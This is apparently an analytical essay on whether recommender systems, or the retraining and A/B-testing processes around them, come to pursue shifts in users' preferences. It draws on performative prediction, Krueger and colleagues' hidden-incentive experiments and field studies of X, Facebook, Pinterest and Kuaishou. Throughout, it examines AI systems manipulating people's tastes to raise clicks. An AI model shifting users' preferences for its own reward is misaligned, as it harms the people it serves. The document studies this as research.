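Farquhar, Carey and Everitt's idea of stability helps to explain these results. They call a delicate part of the world *stable* if harm to it is unlikely unless someone is trying to cause it. They compare it to a puzzle box that opens only under the right pressure in the right places. If preferences are stable, removing the incentive to influence them is a good solution. They suggest that political beliefs may be stable, since people hear from many sides and can think for themselves. But they add that this could fail if the content that most interests someone, given their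 present views, also radicalises them. This is the second version of the two-taste example, with politics in place of a series.

Real recommenders may have other ways of moving all their users in one direction without having a reason to. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*, describe a way that combines two familiar effects. Recommenders show popular items more often, which makes those items even more popular, and people tend to like things more after repeated exposure. Together, these effects could make users more alike and easier to predict without anyone planning it. Unintended influence can therefore be systematic, so it need not cancel out across millions of users.

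Indifference to tastes may even be worse in one respect. An agent that narrows tastes to get later clicks stops when there is nothing left to gain, as the long-horizon model does in the last two days of the first version, but an indifferent model has no such stopping point. It also fails to meet the condition that double effect places on Strategic Bomber, who has to look for a less harmful way to destroy the plant. Suppose that in the second version the film gets 0.59 clicks a day from broad-taste users and the series gets 0.6. The myopic model, and the long-horizon model with a path-specific objective, will show the series and narrow the user's taste for an extra 0.01 clicks a day.

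## Selection: whether the goal belongs to the training and retraining process

A deployed model's parameters are fixed, so only retraining can produce a recommender that responds to a change in how the successive models affect users' tastes. If anything has the goal of shifting those tastes, it may therefore be the training and retraining process.

### Agents as systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit is an agent, since it would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that stops a leak in a pipe is not an agent, since it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

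A thermostat is a borderline case of an agent. If someone alters a heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat will still switch it on whenever the room is cold, making the room colder. The thermostat is not an agent, because it doesn't adapt. But its designers would probably have built a different one had they known about the altered heater, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning the same way. A learned policy is generally not an agent, because it no longer responds to changes in what its actions do, but the training process is one, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment.

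The definition comes with an experimental procedure, illustrated with a mouse on an icy floor. The mouse can go left or right, the ice sometimes makes it slip the wrong way, and the cheese is usually on the right. An experimenter changes one of these facts for many trials in a row, so that the mouse can learn about the change, and then checks whether its habits have changed. If the cheese is now usually on the left, the mouse starts going left. The procedure can also separate means from ends. Once the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adjusting to the ice, so it cared about its position only as a means.

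The same procedure applies to the training processes in the two-taste example. In the first version, long-horizon training would produce a different model if the series didn't narrow tastes, so the process adapts to how recommendations influence people. If taste had no effect on clicks, training would stop responding to what the series does to taste, so narrowing is a means to clicks for this process. Myopic training, with the user's taste as an input, depends only on today's click rates. It produces the same model whatever the series does to tomorrow's taste, so the process is an agent with respect to clicks but not with respect to taste.

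A goal can also belong to a combination of parts that lack it individually. Kenton and colleagues discuss a common design in which a "critic" predicts the reward for each action and an "actor" takes the action with the best prediction. The critic's own objective is only to predict accurately, but the two parts together choose actions for their reward. A diagram that treats the critic as the only agent therefore wrongly implies that the system isn't trying to influence the world. A recommender that ranks items by an accurate forecast of each user's long-term clicks has a similar structure. The forecaster only predicts clicks and the sorting rule only orders items by those predictions, but together they favour items that change users in ways that increase their long-term clicks.

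Kenton and colleagues accept that what their method identifies as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the analyst includes. Their thermostat example also shows how broadly the process that creates a system can be defined. If a thermostat's designers are part of that process, then a recommender's engineers are part of its training process, and perhaps so are the managers who choose the metric.

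### Rewarding predicted clicks

The definition reveals a weakness in Everitt and colleagues' proposal to reward a recommender for the clicks that a separate model of the user predicts. According to their diagram, this reward would remove the incentive to change users' opinions.

Kenton and colleagues reply that the answer depends on where the user model comes from. Engineers would usually train it on past behaviour. If people had reacted to recommendations differently, that behaviour would have been different, and so would the model's predictions and the recommender trained on them. The policy therefore still adapts to how people are influenced, although the original diagram doesn't show this.

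In the first version of the two-taste example, suppose the engineers fit the user model to logs of people who started with a broad taste and then saw the series every day for ten days. These people clicked on 68% of days, mostly because their tastes had narrowed. The model therefore predicts a click rate of 0.68 for the series and 0.5 for the varied feed, and a recommender that maximises predicted clicks shows the series. If the series had not changed their tastes, the click rate in the logs would have been 0.4, and the recommender would have shown the varied feed.

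Everitt and colleagues anticipated part of this. They wrote that the user model must predict what the original user, unaffected by earlier posts, would click, and suggested training it on how many clicks each post would get if offered on its own. In the example, that means using only first-day clicks, which gives 0.4 for the series and restores the varied feed. So the redesign can work, but its safety depends on how engineers collect the training data, which the diagram doesn't show. Kenton and colleagues conclude that such diagrams are reliable only when nothing outside the agent's decisions depends on how the rest of the system works.

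Retraining may make even a careful user model inaccurate. If engineers refit it every month and treat each user's current taste as the original one, then in April the model will treat someone whose taste narrowed in March as having had narrow taste from the start. In the second version, the remedy doesn't prevent the shift at all, because users with broad taste click the series more often from the first day.

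### Models that adapt within a session

A model with fixed parameters can still change its recommendations during a session, because its inputs include the user's latest clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender did this when it worked out each user's leaning before polarising them. But the finished policy could not adapt to a change in how its recommendations affected users. If articles from the opposing side had stopped polarising people, it would still have recommended those articles, because its table of values would not have changed.

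Another program, also with fixed parameters, might show a user the series for a while, check whether their click rate is rising, and return to the varied feed if it isn't. If the series stopped narrowing tastes, this program would usually stop showing it without any retraining. Whether the program has adapted its policy depends on what we call the policy. The rule for choosing today's item has changed, but the complete rule that turns a user's history into a recommendation has not.

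Kenton and colleagues let the mouse learn from earlier trials, which favours treating each day as a trial and the program as an agent. A mouse's brain presumably also follows a fixed rule that turns everything that has happened to it into its next move, but the mouse can still adapt, so following such a rule doesn't show that the program can't. The verdict on frozen policies therefore might not apply to some deployed models, if they respond to evidence about what their recommendations do to people. It would still apply to a model that takes in a long input history without responding to such evidence.

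Frequent updates make it even harder to distinguish the model from the process that retrains it. Yandex Music's recommender receives new parameters every ten minutes, so a listener may get recommendations from several frozen models in one evening, and much of what looks like adaptation by the model is the result of retraining.

### A loop that drifts

A retraining loop can shift tastes without any part of it gaining from the shift. Take the first version of the two-taste example with a supervised recommender that can't see users' tastes and so shows everyone the same thing. Engineers retrain it every day on the latest clicks. A few recommendations are random, which lets the model estimate the click rates of both options. If a share n of users has narrow tastes, the expected clicks per user are

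series: 0.4 + 0.5n  varied feed: 0.5 − 0.3n.

The series does better than the varied feed once more than 12.5% of users have narrow tastes. At 10%, everyone gets the varied feed, but at 15% everyone gets the series, and after ten days about 91% of users have narrow tastes.

The switch to the series at 15% would happen even if the series changed nobody's taste. The effect on taste then makes the switch permanent. With 91% narrow-taste users, the series gets 0.85 clicks and the varied feed only 0.23, so every later model also recommends the series.

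The random recommendations can push the loop past the tipping point. Suppose everyone starts with a broad taste, and one recommendation in a hundred is the series, picked at random. If nobody joins or leaves, the share of narrow-taste users passes 12.5% after 67 days, and the next model shows the series to everyone.

The loop can narrow users' tastes even when this loses clicks, so the fact that it ends up with more clicks in the original example doesn't show that it is pursuing them indirectly. Suppose narrow-taste users are bored and click the series with probability 0.3 instead of 0.9. The tipping point rises to 50%. If 60% of users already have narrow tastes, the series gets 0.34 clicks and the varied feed 0.32, so the model shows the series. Once the remaining users' tastes have narrowed too, the click rate has fallen to 0.30, which is less than the varied feed would have kept getting.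 The loop doesn't turn back, because by then the varied feed would get only 0.20.

This is a problem for a loose reading of Kenton and colleagues' definition. The loop that starts with only broad-taste users would never tip if the series had no effect on taste, so its policy does depend on how its actions influence people. But that dependence can reduce clicks as easily as increase them. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies the right agents, assuming that every agent responds to a change in the way that best serves its goal. This loop does not respond that way. To show that a loop pursues a shift, one has to show that it would stop causing the shift if the shift no longer increased clicks.

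Drift can also change who uses a service. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulates a recommender with two groups of users, in which people who get a favourable decision stay on the platform. One group ends up as 8.9% of users, although it was not underrepresented at the start. The paper calls this outcome "simply a property of the closed-loop dynamics".

A recent result gives some reason to expect less drift. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, considers a platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and displays videos with high predictions more prominently, which makes people watch them longer. Let s be the part of the watch time that doesn't depend on the model, such as the part due to the video's quality, and let β be the strength of the model's influence. Retraining then gives

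new prediction = (s + β × old prediction) / (1 + δ),

where δ is a penalty on large predictions. If β is the same for every video and δ is large enough, repeated retraining converges to predictions proportional to s. This holds however strong the model's influence is, and whatever the first model predicted.

The result is less reassuring when β varies. Suppose two videos have the same s of 2 minutes, but β is 0.5 for one and 0.8 for the other. Without a penalty, the predictions settle at 4 and 10 minutes, so the loop strongly favours the video whose audience is easier to influence. With δ = 1, they settle at 1.33 and 1.67 minutes, so the gap is smaller but the same video still ranks higher. Hardt's basic model also assumes that s stays fixed. It describes people who watch what they are shown, whereas in the two-taste example people's wants change permanently, and where the loop ends up depends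 on where it started.

### Stable models and optimal models

Both the tipping point and Hardt's result belong to the study of *performative prediction*, which concerns predictions that affect what they predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, survey the field, which Perdomo and colleagues founded in 2020. Let D(θ) be the data that result from deploying a model with parameters θ, and let Risk(θ, D) be the model's average loss on data D. There are two ways for a model to be best:

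- It is *performatively stable* if no other model does better on the data it produces: θ minimises Risk(·, D(θ)), with the data held fixed.
- It is *performatively optimal* if no other model does better on its own data: θ minimises Risk(θ, D(θ)), with the data changing along with the model.

Each retraining picks the best model for the data that the previous model produced. If this process settles, it settles on a stable model, which is the best one for the data it produces itself. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, because the data it generates never contradict it. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that a stable model can be far from optimal.

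The two-taste example fits these definitions if we let users come and go. Suppose 5% of users leave each day and people with broad tastes replace them. If everyone gets the varied feed, the population settles at all broad tastes and 0.50 clicks per user per day. If everyone gets the series, it settles at about 79% narrow tastes and 0.80 clicks. Both policies are stable because the varied feed gets more clicks than the series among broad-taste users (0.5 to 0.4), and the series gets more in the mostly narrow population (0.80 to 0.26). Only the series is optimal, whether measured by clicks or by prediction accuracy. Ordinary retraining can therefore stay at the varied feed indefinitely, even though switching everyone to the series would eventually produce more clicks.

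Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if the loss curves sharply enough relative to how much the data change when the model changes. The example violates this condition because a tiny change in predictions can put the series ahead of the varied feed, and the whole population then follows.

*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) divides a model's performance into the part that comes from *learning*, or doing well on the current data, and the part that comes from *steering*, or moving people towards data on which the model does better. Suppose the platform replaces the varied feed with the series in a population of broad-taste users. This loses 0.10 clicks per day on the current users, but the change in the population then adds 0.40. Training on past data accounts only for the 0.10 loss, so it keeps the varied feed. To register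 the 0.40, a process has to deploy the series and wait, or model how people will change.

Hardt and colleagues also prove that the gain from steering is limited by the platform's *performative power*, which is how much it could change its users' data, on average, through the choices open to it. Measuring performative power is therefore a way to examine Freitas-Groff's doubt about real recommenders. If no available model changes users much, there is little steering to select for. High performative power doesn't prove that preferences can shift, because people who click whatever is at the top of the page also raise it.

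### A test that selects for the shift

Hardt and colleagues list A/B testing among the methods that can reward steering. In an A/B test, a platform gives two random groups of users different versions of its service and keeps the one with the better result. Such a test is an *outer loop*, a process that compares whole models or training settings by their results and keeps the better ones.

Suppose a platform tests an always-narrow feed against an always-varied one on users with broad tastes, and counts all clicks during the test. In the first version of the example, the outcome depends on how long the test lasts.

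| Length of test | Clicks per user, always narrow | Clicks per user, always varied | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.40 | 0.50 | Varied |
| 2 days | 0.90 | 1.00 | Varied |
| 3 days | 1.48 | 1.50 | Varied |
| 4 days | 2.12 | 2.00 | Narrow |
| 10 days | 6.77 | 5.00 | Narrow |

If the test lasts four days or more, the platform adopts the narrow feed because it narrows tastes. Without that effect, the narrow feed would earn 0.4 clicks a day and lose a test of any length. Neither feed plans ahead or contains any information about how tastes change. The always-narrow feed is about as simple as a recommender can be, and only the test has a long time horizon.

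The result also depends on the metric. If the platform compared only the clicks on the last day of the test, the feeds would tie in a two-day test and the narrow feed would win in any longer test. Chance can also affect the result if the groups are too small. The platform would need about 30,000 users in each group to reliably detect the difference of 0.02 clicks in a three-day test, but only a few dozen to detect the difference of 1.77 after ten days.

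Selection and drift can lead to opposite results. With only broad-taste users and no random recommendations, daily retraining keeps the varied feed, while a four-day test switches to the series. With bored users, 60% of whom start with narrow tastes, daily retraining switches to the series, while a test of nine days or more keeps the varied feed. An outer loop that runs long enough reverses its choice when shifting users' preferences is no longer beneficial, but the drifting loop did not.

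An outer loop can favour a feed that narrows users' tastes only if someone or something proposes one for testing. The proposer doesn't need to intend that effect. An engineer might suggest the feed because it is cheaper to run, and the loop would then keep it because of its effect on users.

### Krueger and colleagues' experiments

In 2020 Krueger and colleagues showed that an outer loop can reveal an incentive that was hidden from the learners inside it. They used population-based training, in which many learners train in parallel. At regular intervals, copies of the best 20% replace the worst 20%, and the procedure randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. The procedure copies parameters as well as settings, so it can directly spread a behaviour that one learner found by chance.

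Learners trained with plain gradient descent passed the supervised test, in which a bad prediction now makes the next one easier. With population-based training, which graded learners on their loss at the last step of each interval, large populations often failed it. The prisoner's dilemma test gave similar results. Learners trained to maximize only the current reward almost always defected when they trained alone, but often cooperated when population-based training copied the best performers.

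Failures were more common with short intervals, which allow more rounds of copying, and with large populations, which are more likely to contain an unusually far-sighted learner. Krueger and colleagues expected the outer loop to work because it judges results over more than one step. That can't be the whole explanation, since some populations cooperated even when copying took place after every step. The researchers suggest that the procedure also favours cooperation through a correlation, because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too and is now receiving the benefit. With a different outer loop that simply maximised total reward over each interval, cooperation appeared only when intervals were longer than one step, which supports the view that there are two mechanisms.

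The same correlation explains why myopic Q-learning agents mostly cooperated in three of five runs. In a larger set of 30 runs, only 10 agents mostly cooperated. Krueger and colleagues had also given each agent an artificial memory of a bad experience with defecting and started it in the cooperative state. Without this setup, the agents always learned to defect. The experiment shows that myopic training can fail to produce myopic behaviour, but not that it often does.

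As a remedy, they proposed *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. The benefit of a learner's sacrifice then goes to whichever learner comes next, so the sacrifice gives it no advantage when the outer loop compares the learners. In both tests, context swapping reduced undesired behaviour to nearly the level without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of ten with copying after every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

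They then trained recommenders in the news simulation that Farquhar, Carey and Everitt later reused, with and without copying the most accurate ones. Over 20 trials, copying made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made the users' interests and the mix of users change faster, and the interests changed more overall. Within a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted of a single type of user.

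Krueger and colleagues built drift into this simulation, so tastes changed with or without copying, and the relevant question is how much copying added. They compared recommenders at equal accuracy and found that copying was associated with larger shifts above 60% accuracy and smaller ones below it. They infer that only fairly strong recommenders can take advantage of the shift. This is plausible, but a comparison of this kind can't show that copying favoured recommenders because of the shifts they caused.

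Farquhar, Carey and Everitt's rerun comes closer to showing that the goal belongs to the training and retraining process. Users' preferences drifted less when the score used to choose which recommenders to copy left out the recommender's influence on those preferences. The reduction in drift is a reasonable estimate of how much selection had contributed, and the remaining drift came from the loop itself.

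Context swapping failed in the news simulation. Krueger and colleagues found that it mainly slowed learning when there was no copying, and made no significant difference to the shifts when there was. They think this is because the copies of the environment diverge, so the best recommendations in one are no longer the best in another. Farquhar and colleagues add that each recommender eventually returns to users it has already influenced, so the method only weakens the incentive. A real platform would have both problems, since it can't keep many identical populations of users and move its models between them.

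### Whether an effect that selection favours is a goal

Biologists often say what a trait is for without assuming that anyone wanted it. The heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound, but only pumping is its function. The philosopher Larry Wright argued in *Functions* (1973) that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. We have hearts because they pump, and would have them even if they were silent. Ruth Millikan, in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), added a history of copying to the definition. Roughly, an effect is a thing's function if earlier things of its kind had that effect and were copied partly because of it, leading to the present one. Philosophers call such views *selected-effect* theories.

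These theories give the best case for saying that a recommender is *for* shifting preferences. In the first version of the two-taste example, a platform that runs a ten-day test keeps the always-narrow feed because that feed got more clicks, and it got more clicks only because it narrowed tastes. Narrowing therefore explains why the feed is there, just as pumping explains why the heart is there. Population-based training meets Millikan's condition almost literally, since it copies successful learners. Ordinary retraining comes close to meeting it when a new model inherits the parameters of the old one.

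The argument doesn't extend to every shift that a loop produces. The philosopher Elliott Sober described a toy that sorts balls by letting the smallest fall through its holes. The smallest balls happen to be green, so the toy selects green balls, but it selects them for their size. Similarly, a one-day test in the second version picks the narrow feed because it gets 0.6 clicks and the varied feed gets 0.5, before any change in taste can affect the result. The narrow feed does narrow tastes, but that is not its function, because the test didn't select it for that effect.

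A ten-day test in the second version is harder to classify. The shift accounts for most of the narrow feed's lead, but the feed would have won without it. If the test only picks one winner, the shift doesn't seem to explain the result. In population-based training, where a learner with a larger lead can be copied more often, the shift could explain why such feeds became so common.

The drifting loop is a problem for Wright's version of the theory. After the tipping point, the recommender keeps showing the series because the series has narrowed people's tastes, so narrowing explains why that policy persists. Christopher Boorse raised a similar objection against Wright in 1976. In his example, gas leaking from a hose knocks out the scientist who would have repaired the hose. The leak continues because it knocked the scientist out, but no one would call that the leak's function. Millikan's theory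 handles both cases better because it requires that the effect helped earlier copies win out over alternatives. The leak has no earlier copies, and although the drifting loop has earlier models, with bored users it keeps showing the series even though the varied feed would have earned more.

Even where a shift is a function, it may not be a goal. A heart has the function of pumping blood, but it has no goal of doing so, and natural selection did not aim to produce hearts. Selected-effect theories explain a thing by its past, while a goal guides behaviour towards a future result. If the series stopped narrowing tastes, narrowing would still be the function of the deployed feed, just as pumping is still the function of a damaged heart, but the feed would keep showing the series and do nothing to restore the effect.

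This objection is decisive for the deployed model but weaker for the training and retraining process. If the series stopped working, the process would drop it after the next ten-day test, and if another item narrowed tastes more profitably, a later test would lead the process to adopt that item instead. The process can reach the same result by different means, which is much of what Bennett's unity condition requires. It is also an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition. If a mouse can want cheese because it learns where the cheese is, then the fact that the process learns what to recommend is some reason to think it can have a goal too.

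But the two learn differently. After enough trials, the mouse can turn towards the cheese before reaching it. An A/B test makes no prediction about what a feed will do to people, so the platform finds out that narrowing tastes raises clicks only after a feed has narrowed the tastes of actual users. The process also doesn't select for narrow tastes as such. If a new feed earned as many clicks and left tastes alone, the test would rate it equally highly, and no one at the platform would think the feed was broken. At most, then, the process has clicks as its goal and has found narrowing tastes as a means to them. Whether the test reveals this means can depend on whether someone at the company set it to run for three days or four.

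## What is known about recommenders in use

Whether training can favour a shift in users' preferences depends on how long a period its rewards and tests cover. A few companies have published these details for recommenders with hundreds of millions of users. Researchers have also run field experiments on whether feeds change what people think, but rarely on the same systems.

### Training methods and time horizons

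YouTube's early recommender relied mainly on click-through rate. It moved to watch time and session length around 2011 or 2012, according to Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026) in *Agentic AI*. In 2018 Google researchers described a YouTube recommender trained with REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning method that makes a choice more likely the more reward followed it. That year Facebook also released Horizon, a reinforcement-learning platform that it used for tasks such as deciding which notifications to send.

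Pinterest, where people save images called Pins to personal boards, now gets a longer horizon from supervised learning. Like X, it ranks items by a weighted sum of predicted reactions. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, describe how the company added predictions of what users do afterwards. For each recommendation in the log, the engineers follow the user to the end of the session and add up the later saves, downloads and screenshots:

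reward = r₁ + γ · r₂ + γ² · r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the value of the next action, r₂ is the value of the one after it, and so on, and γ reduces the weight of later actions. The model learns to predict this sum much as it would predict a click. In a test on the home feed, the change raised weekly active users by 0.1%.

Pinterest also rewards engagement outside a user's established interests. Its engineers doubled the training weight of Pins that a user had engaged with but that were unlike any of those interests. The share of weekly users active in at least two areas of interest rose by 0.18%. Wang and colleagues want this increase because they think finding new uses for Pinterest helps keep people coming back. Doubling the weight is close to rewarding a preference shift, though towards broader tastes rather than the narrower ones Russell worried about. But the measure can't distinguish a new interest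 from an old one that Pinterest had failed to notice.

A second Pinterest team, Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues (2025), extended the horizon to a week. In *Save, Revisit, Retain*, they trained the model to predict whether a user would save a Pin and return to it on the same day or within the next six days. In a two-month test on 24 million users, this raised the number of active users by 0.1%. The team chose supervised learning because they thought existing reinforcement-learning methods could not handle sequences that last several days and contain thousands of recommendations.

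Other platforms do use reinforcement learning to optimise over long horizons. *RecoMind* (2025) describes a recommender trained to maximise a user's satisfaction over a whole session. In a test on 40 million users of a video platform, it produced 15.8% more views of at least ten seconds than a policy that optimised only one step ahead. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a system at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, that estimates the lifelong value of the relationship between a viewer and a creator. On Kuaishou's short-video feed, it raised average watch time by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%.

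Kuaishou has also built a generative recommender, OneRec, which produces a code for the next video the way a language model produces the next word. According to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), the model first learns to predict which videos the older system showed people. In a later stage, it generates 512 videos for each of a small sample of users, and a separate network scores them on predicted reactions such as likes and watch time. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to generate the videos that scored above average. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) adds a reward based on real watch time. A video earns +1 if the user watched it for unusually long compared with earlier videos of similar length, −1 if the user marked it as disliked, and 0 otherwise.

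| System | Training method | What the reward or label counts | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinterest, later engagement | Supervised | Saves, downloads and screenshots after a recommendation | End of the session |
| Pinterest, revisits | Supervised | Saving a Pin and coming back to it | Up to a week |
| RecoMind | Reinforcement learning | User feedback throughout a session | End of the session |
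| Kuaishou, viewers and creators | Reinforcement learning | Value of a viewer's interactions with a creator | "Lifelong" |
| Kuaishou, OneRec | Supervised, then both together | Predicted reactions to one video | One video |
| Kuaishou, OneRec-V2 | Supervised, then both together | Watch time of one video, and dislikes | One video |

### Why the training method no longer settles the horizon

Supervised recommenders can have a longer horizon than those trained by reinforcement learning, though the opposite is common. Pinterest credits its supervised models for what users do later in the session or the week, while the reinforcement learning in Kuaishou's OneRec rewards only the reaction to a single video. Kuaishou also trains OneRec with both methods at the same time, so it doesn't belong to either category alone.

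The first version of the two-taste example shows why the horizon matters more. Suppose a platform has been running the myopic recommender with a few random recommendations, and engineers use the log to train a supervised model that predicts a user's clicks over three days. A broad-taste user who gets the varied feed today will average 1.5 clicks over the three days. One who gets the series will average 0.4 clicks today, rising to 0.58 on each of the next two days because there is a 20% chance that the user's taste has narrowed. The total is 1.56 clicks, so the supervised model ranks the series first. A reinforcement learner rewarded only for today's click would choose the varied feed.

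If its label covered two days, the supervised model would also choose the varied feed, by 1.00 to 0.98. Tastes usually take much longer than a session to change, so Pinterest's session rewards probably give the model little credit for changing them. The revisit label could more plausibly reward such a change, since someone who becomes fonder of a subject within the week may be more likely to return to a saved Pin about it. Jiang and colleagues don't test whether this happens.

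Engineers can also choose a short-term reward for its connection with later use, although the model optimises the short-term reward itself. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* justifies using watch time partly by its close correlation with how much people use the app over seven days. Wang and colleagues chose their rewards by looking for behaviours that preceded a lasting rise from at most one active day a week to at least three.

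Platforms then test the results over weeks. When Pinterest first penalised Pins that people opened and abandoned in under a second, overall results on the home feed improved, but engineers later found that less active users were becoming less likely to return. They shortened the threshold for these users to half a second and tested again for a month, and the decline disappeared. This testing is an outer loop around the model, with a longer horizon than the model's own, and it led the engineers to change a decision that the short-term results had favoured.

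These tests also weaken part of Freitas-Groff's doubt that a system could learn from such small effects. Kuaishou treats a 0.02% gain in retention as important and has enough users to detect it. A company that keeps changes with gains this small could easily keep one that works by slightly shifting users' preferences. The tests don't show whether any company has done so, and for most platforms outsiders can't check. Gamba and colleagues note that the large platforms' ranking models are proprietary. The methods of Pinterest and Kuaishou may not be typical.

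### Experiments on political attitudes

The best field experiments on feeds mostly concern politics. For a long time, their main finding was that changing the feed changed what people saw but not their opinions. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. The users saw different political content and spent less time on the platforms, but the researchers detected no effect on their political attitudes or polarisation. Another experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, substantially reduced how much users saw from politically like-minded sources. Those users also saw less uncivil content, but did not become measurably less polarised.

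*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason for the null results. In summer 2023, the researchers paid 4,965 American X users to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed before, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

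Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no detectable effect on political attitudes, but switching the other way moved an overall index of those attitudes 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25.2% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching to the algorithmic feed also made people's policy priorities more conservative, by 0.11 standard deviations. Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how warmly they felt towards each party.

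The explanation may be that the algorithm changed whom people followed. It showed more conservative posts and fewer from news organisations, and users who switched to it began to follow more conservative activists. Those accounts would have kept appearing if the users had gone back to the chronological feed. Taking the algorithm away from someone who has used it for years therefore doesn't undo its effects, and the Meta experiments may have missed an effect that was already there. But users had chosen their original feeds, so the two groups may also have differed in how easily the algorithm could influence them. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other measured differences, but acknowledge that traits such as a desire for control could still matter.

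Some of these changes are not preference shifts. Seeing more conservative posts is a change in exposure, and spending more time on X is a change in engagement. Following a new account may only mean that the user found someone whose views they already shared. A changed opinion about the Trump investigations is a change of belief. The change in policy priorities comes closest to a preference shift, because it concerns what people want the government to deal with, but it is measured against a chronological feed rather than the random recommendations Carroll and colleagues used as a baseline.

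*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) shows that deliberately changing the ranking of posts can change users' feelings within days. During the 2024 presidential campaign, researchers used a language model to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days, showing them either more or fewer posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes. This changed their feelings towards the other party by two points on a 100-point scale. X's own algorithm did not affect these feelings in the 2023 experiment, perhaps because it also changed the mix of posts in many other ways.

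Experiments on YouTube-style recommendations have found less effect on viewers' attitudes. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a site resembling YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total. In three of them, participants watched a first video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more from lists of recommendations. Some participants got lists in which three of the four videos took the same side as the one they had just watched, while others got evenly balanced lists. The slanted lists changed what people watched but had no detectable polarising effect on their attitudes. In the fourth experiment, videos that grew steadily more extreme didn't have the expected effect either.

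The first video did affect the attitudes of moderates, so the surveys could detect at least some changes of opinion, which makes the null result for recommendations more informative. But that result covers only sessions of 15 to 30 minutes, and Liu and colleagues don't rule out slower effects or effects on a small number of vulnerable people.

Tastes in entertainment, which are closer to the two-taste example, have received much less attention in these experiments.

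### A temporary campaign with lasting effects

The sleep-reminder experiment, which Luo and colleagues published in 2026, comes closer to showing a retraining loop at work. The platform ran the campaign from 29 April to 6 May 2022 and randomly assigned 10% of its users to it. The researchers followed 100,000 of those users and 100,000 others. For users in the campaign, the recommender added a small bonus to the reminders' scores at night. The bonus ended once a user had received one reminder, so the platform directly changed at most one recommendation per person, on a service that shows the average user about 400 videos a day.

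Only 18.5% of the users in the campaign received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the others, but the campaign group's late-night use was still 3.6% higher eight weeks later. Total use rose by 2.2% during the campaign and stayed nearly 1% higher for about six weeks. People who never opened the app at night showed no effect, which suggests that the randomisation and the bonus worked as intended.

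Luo and colleagues think the recommender learned from the responses to the reminders that some users liked celebrity content. In support, they found that the recommender kept showing the campaign group a different mix of videos after the bonus ended, with the largest gains in categories popular with fans of celebrity content. Users also became more likely to watch what the recommender showed them in nearly all categories. If the reminders had worked as advertisements for celebrities, this increase would probably have been concentrated in related categories.

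This is good evidence that the feed changed, but the researchers inferred the recommender's learning from its output without observing the updates. Some details fit their account less well. Games gained more share than celebrity entertainment and kept it, while celebrity entertainment lost more than half of its gain after the campaign. People who stay up later might also watch different things at three in the morning, which would change their feeds even if the recommender had learned nothing about celebrities. Luo and colleagues also report that the recommender increased celebrity content most for users who had seen a moderate amount of it before, but the differences between the groups are small compared with their margins of error.

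If their account is right, the campaign produced a lasting change in exposure and engagement without shifting preferences. If the reminders gave people a habit of watching at night, the campaign shifted what they wanted, and the recommender then learned to serve the new habit. The log would look similar in both cases. Either way, a platform can cause a lasting change through data it collected for another purpose.

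### What these studies can show about goals

A randomised experiment on exposure can establish the first two of the four claims in Russell's argument, that tastes have moved and that recommendations moved them. The X experiment establishes both for political priorities. Switching the algorithm on also raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations, but that doesn't establish the third claim, that the shift raised the algorithm's reward. The algorithm showed people more popular posts, which could have raised engagement even if nobody's politics had changed. The researchers did not change how X trained or selected its models, so the experiment provides no evidence for or against the fourth claim, that the algorithm learned to produce the shift because it raised the reward.

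Audits with automated accounts bear less directly on the question. Researchers program the accounts to watch certain videos and record what the platform recommends next. Liu and colleagues review two such studies of YouTube with rather different results. Haroon and colleagues used 100,000 automated accounts and concluded that YouTube directed right-wing users to extreme content. Hosseinmardi and colleagues gave accounts the histories of real users and found that soon after an account with an extremist history switched to moderate videos, the recommendations stopped reflecting that history. Such audits can show that a recommender offers extreme content and to whom, but they can't establish even the first of Russell's claims, because an automated account has no preferences to shift.

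A model's reward and the period it covers are better evidence on the fourth claim than a large experiment on users. A model trained only on the reaction to each video gets no credit for changing what the user will want next week. X's published formula also adds up predictions of immediate reactions. If the 2023 feed worked the same way, the deployed model most likely produced the conservative shift as a by-product. The process that selected the model could still have favored shifting preferences, since the company may have chosen the weights in tests that lasted for weeks. An outsider would also need to know how long those tests ran and what they measured.

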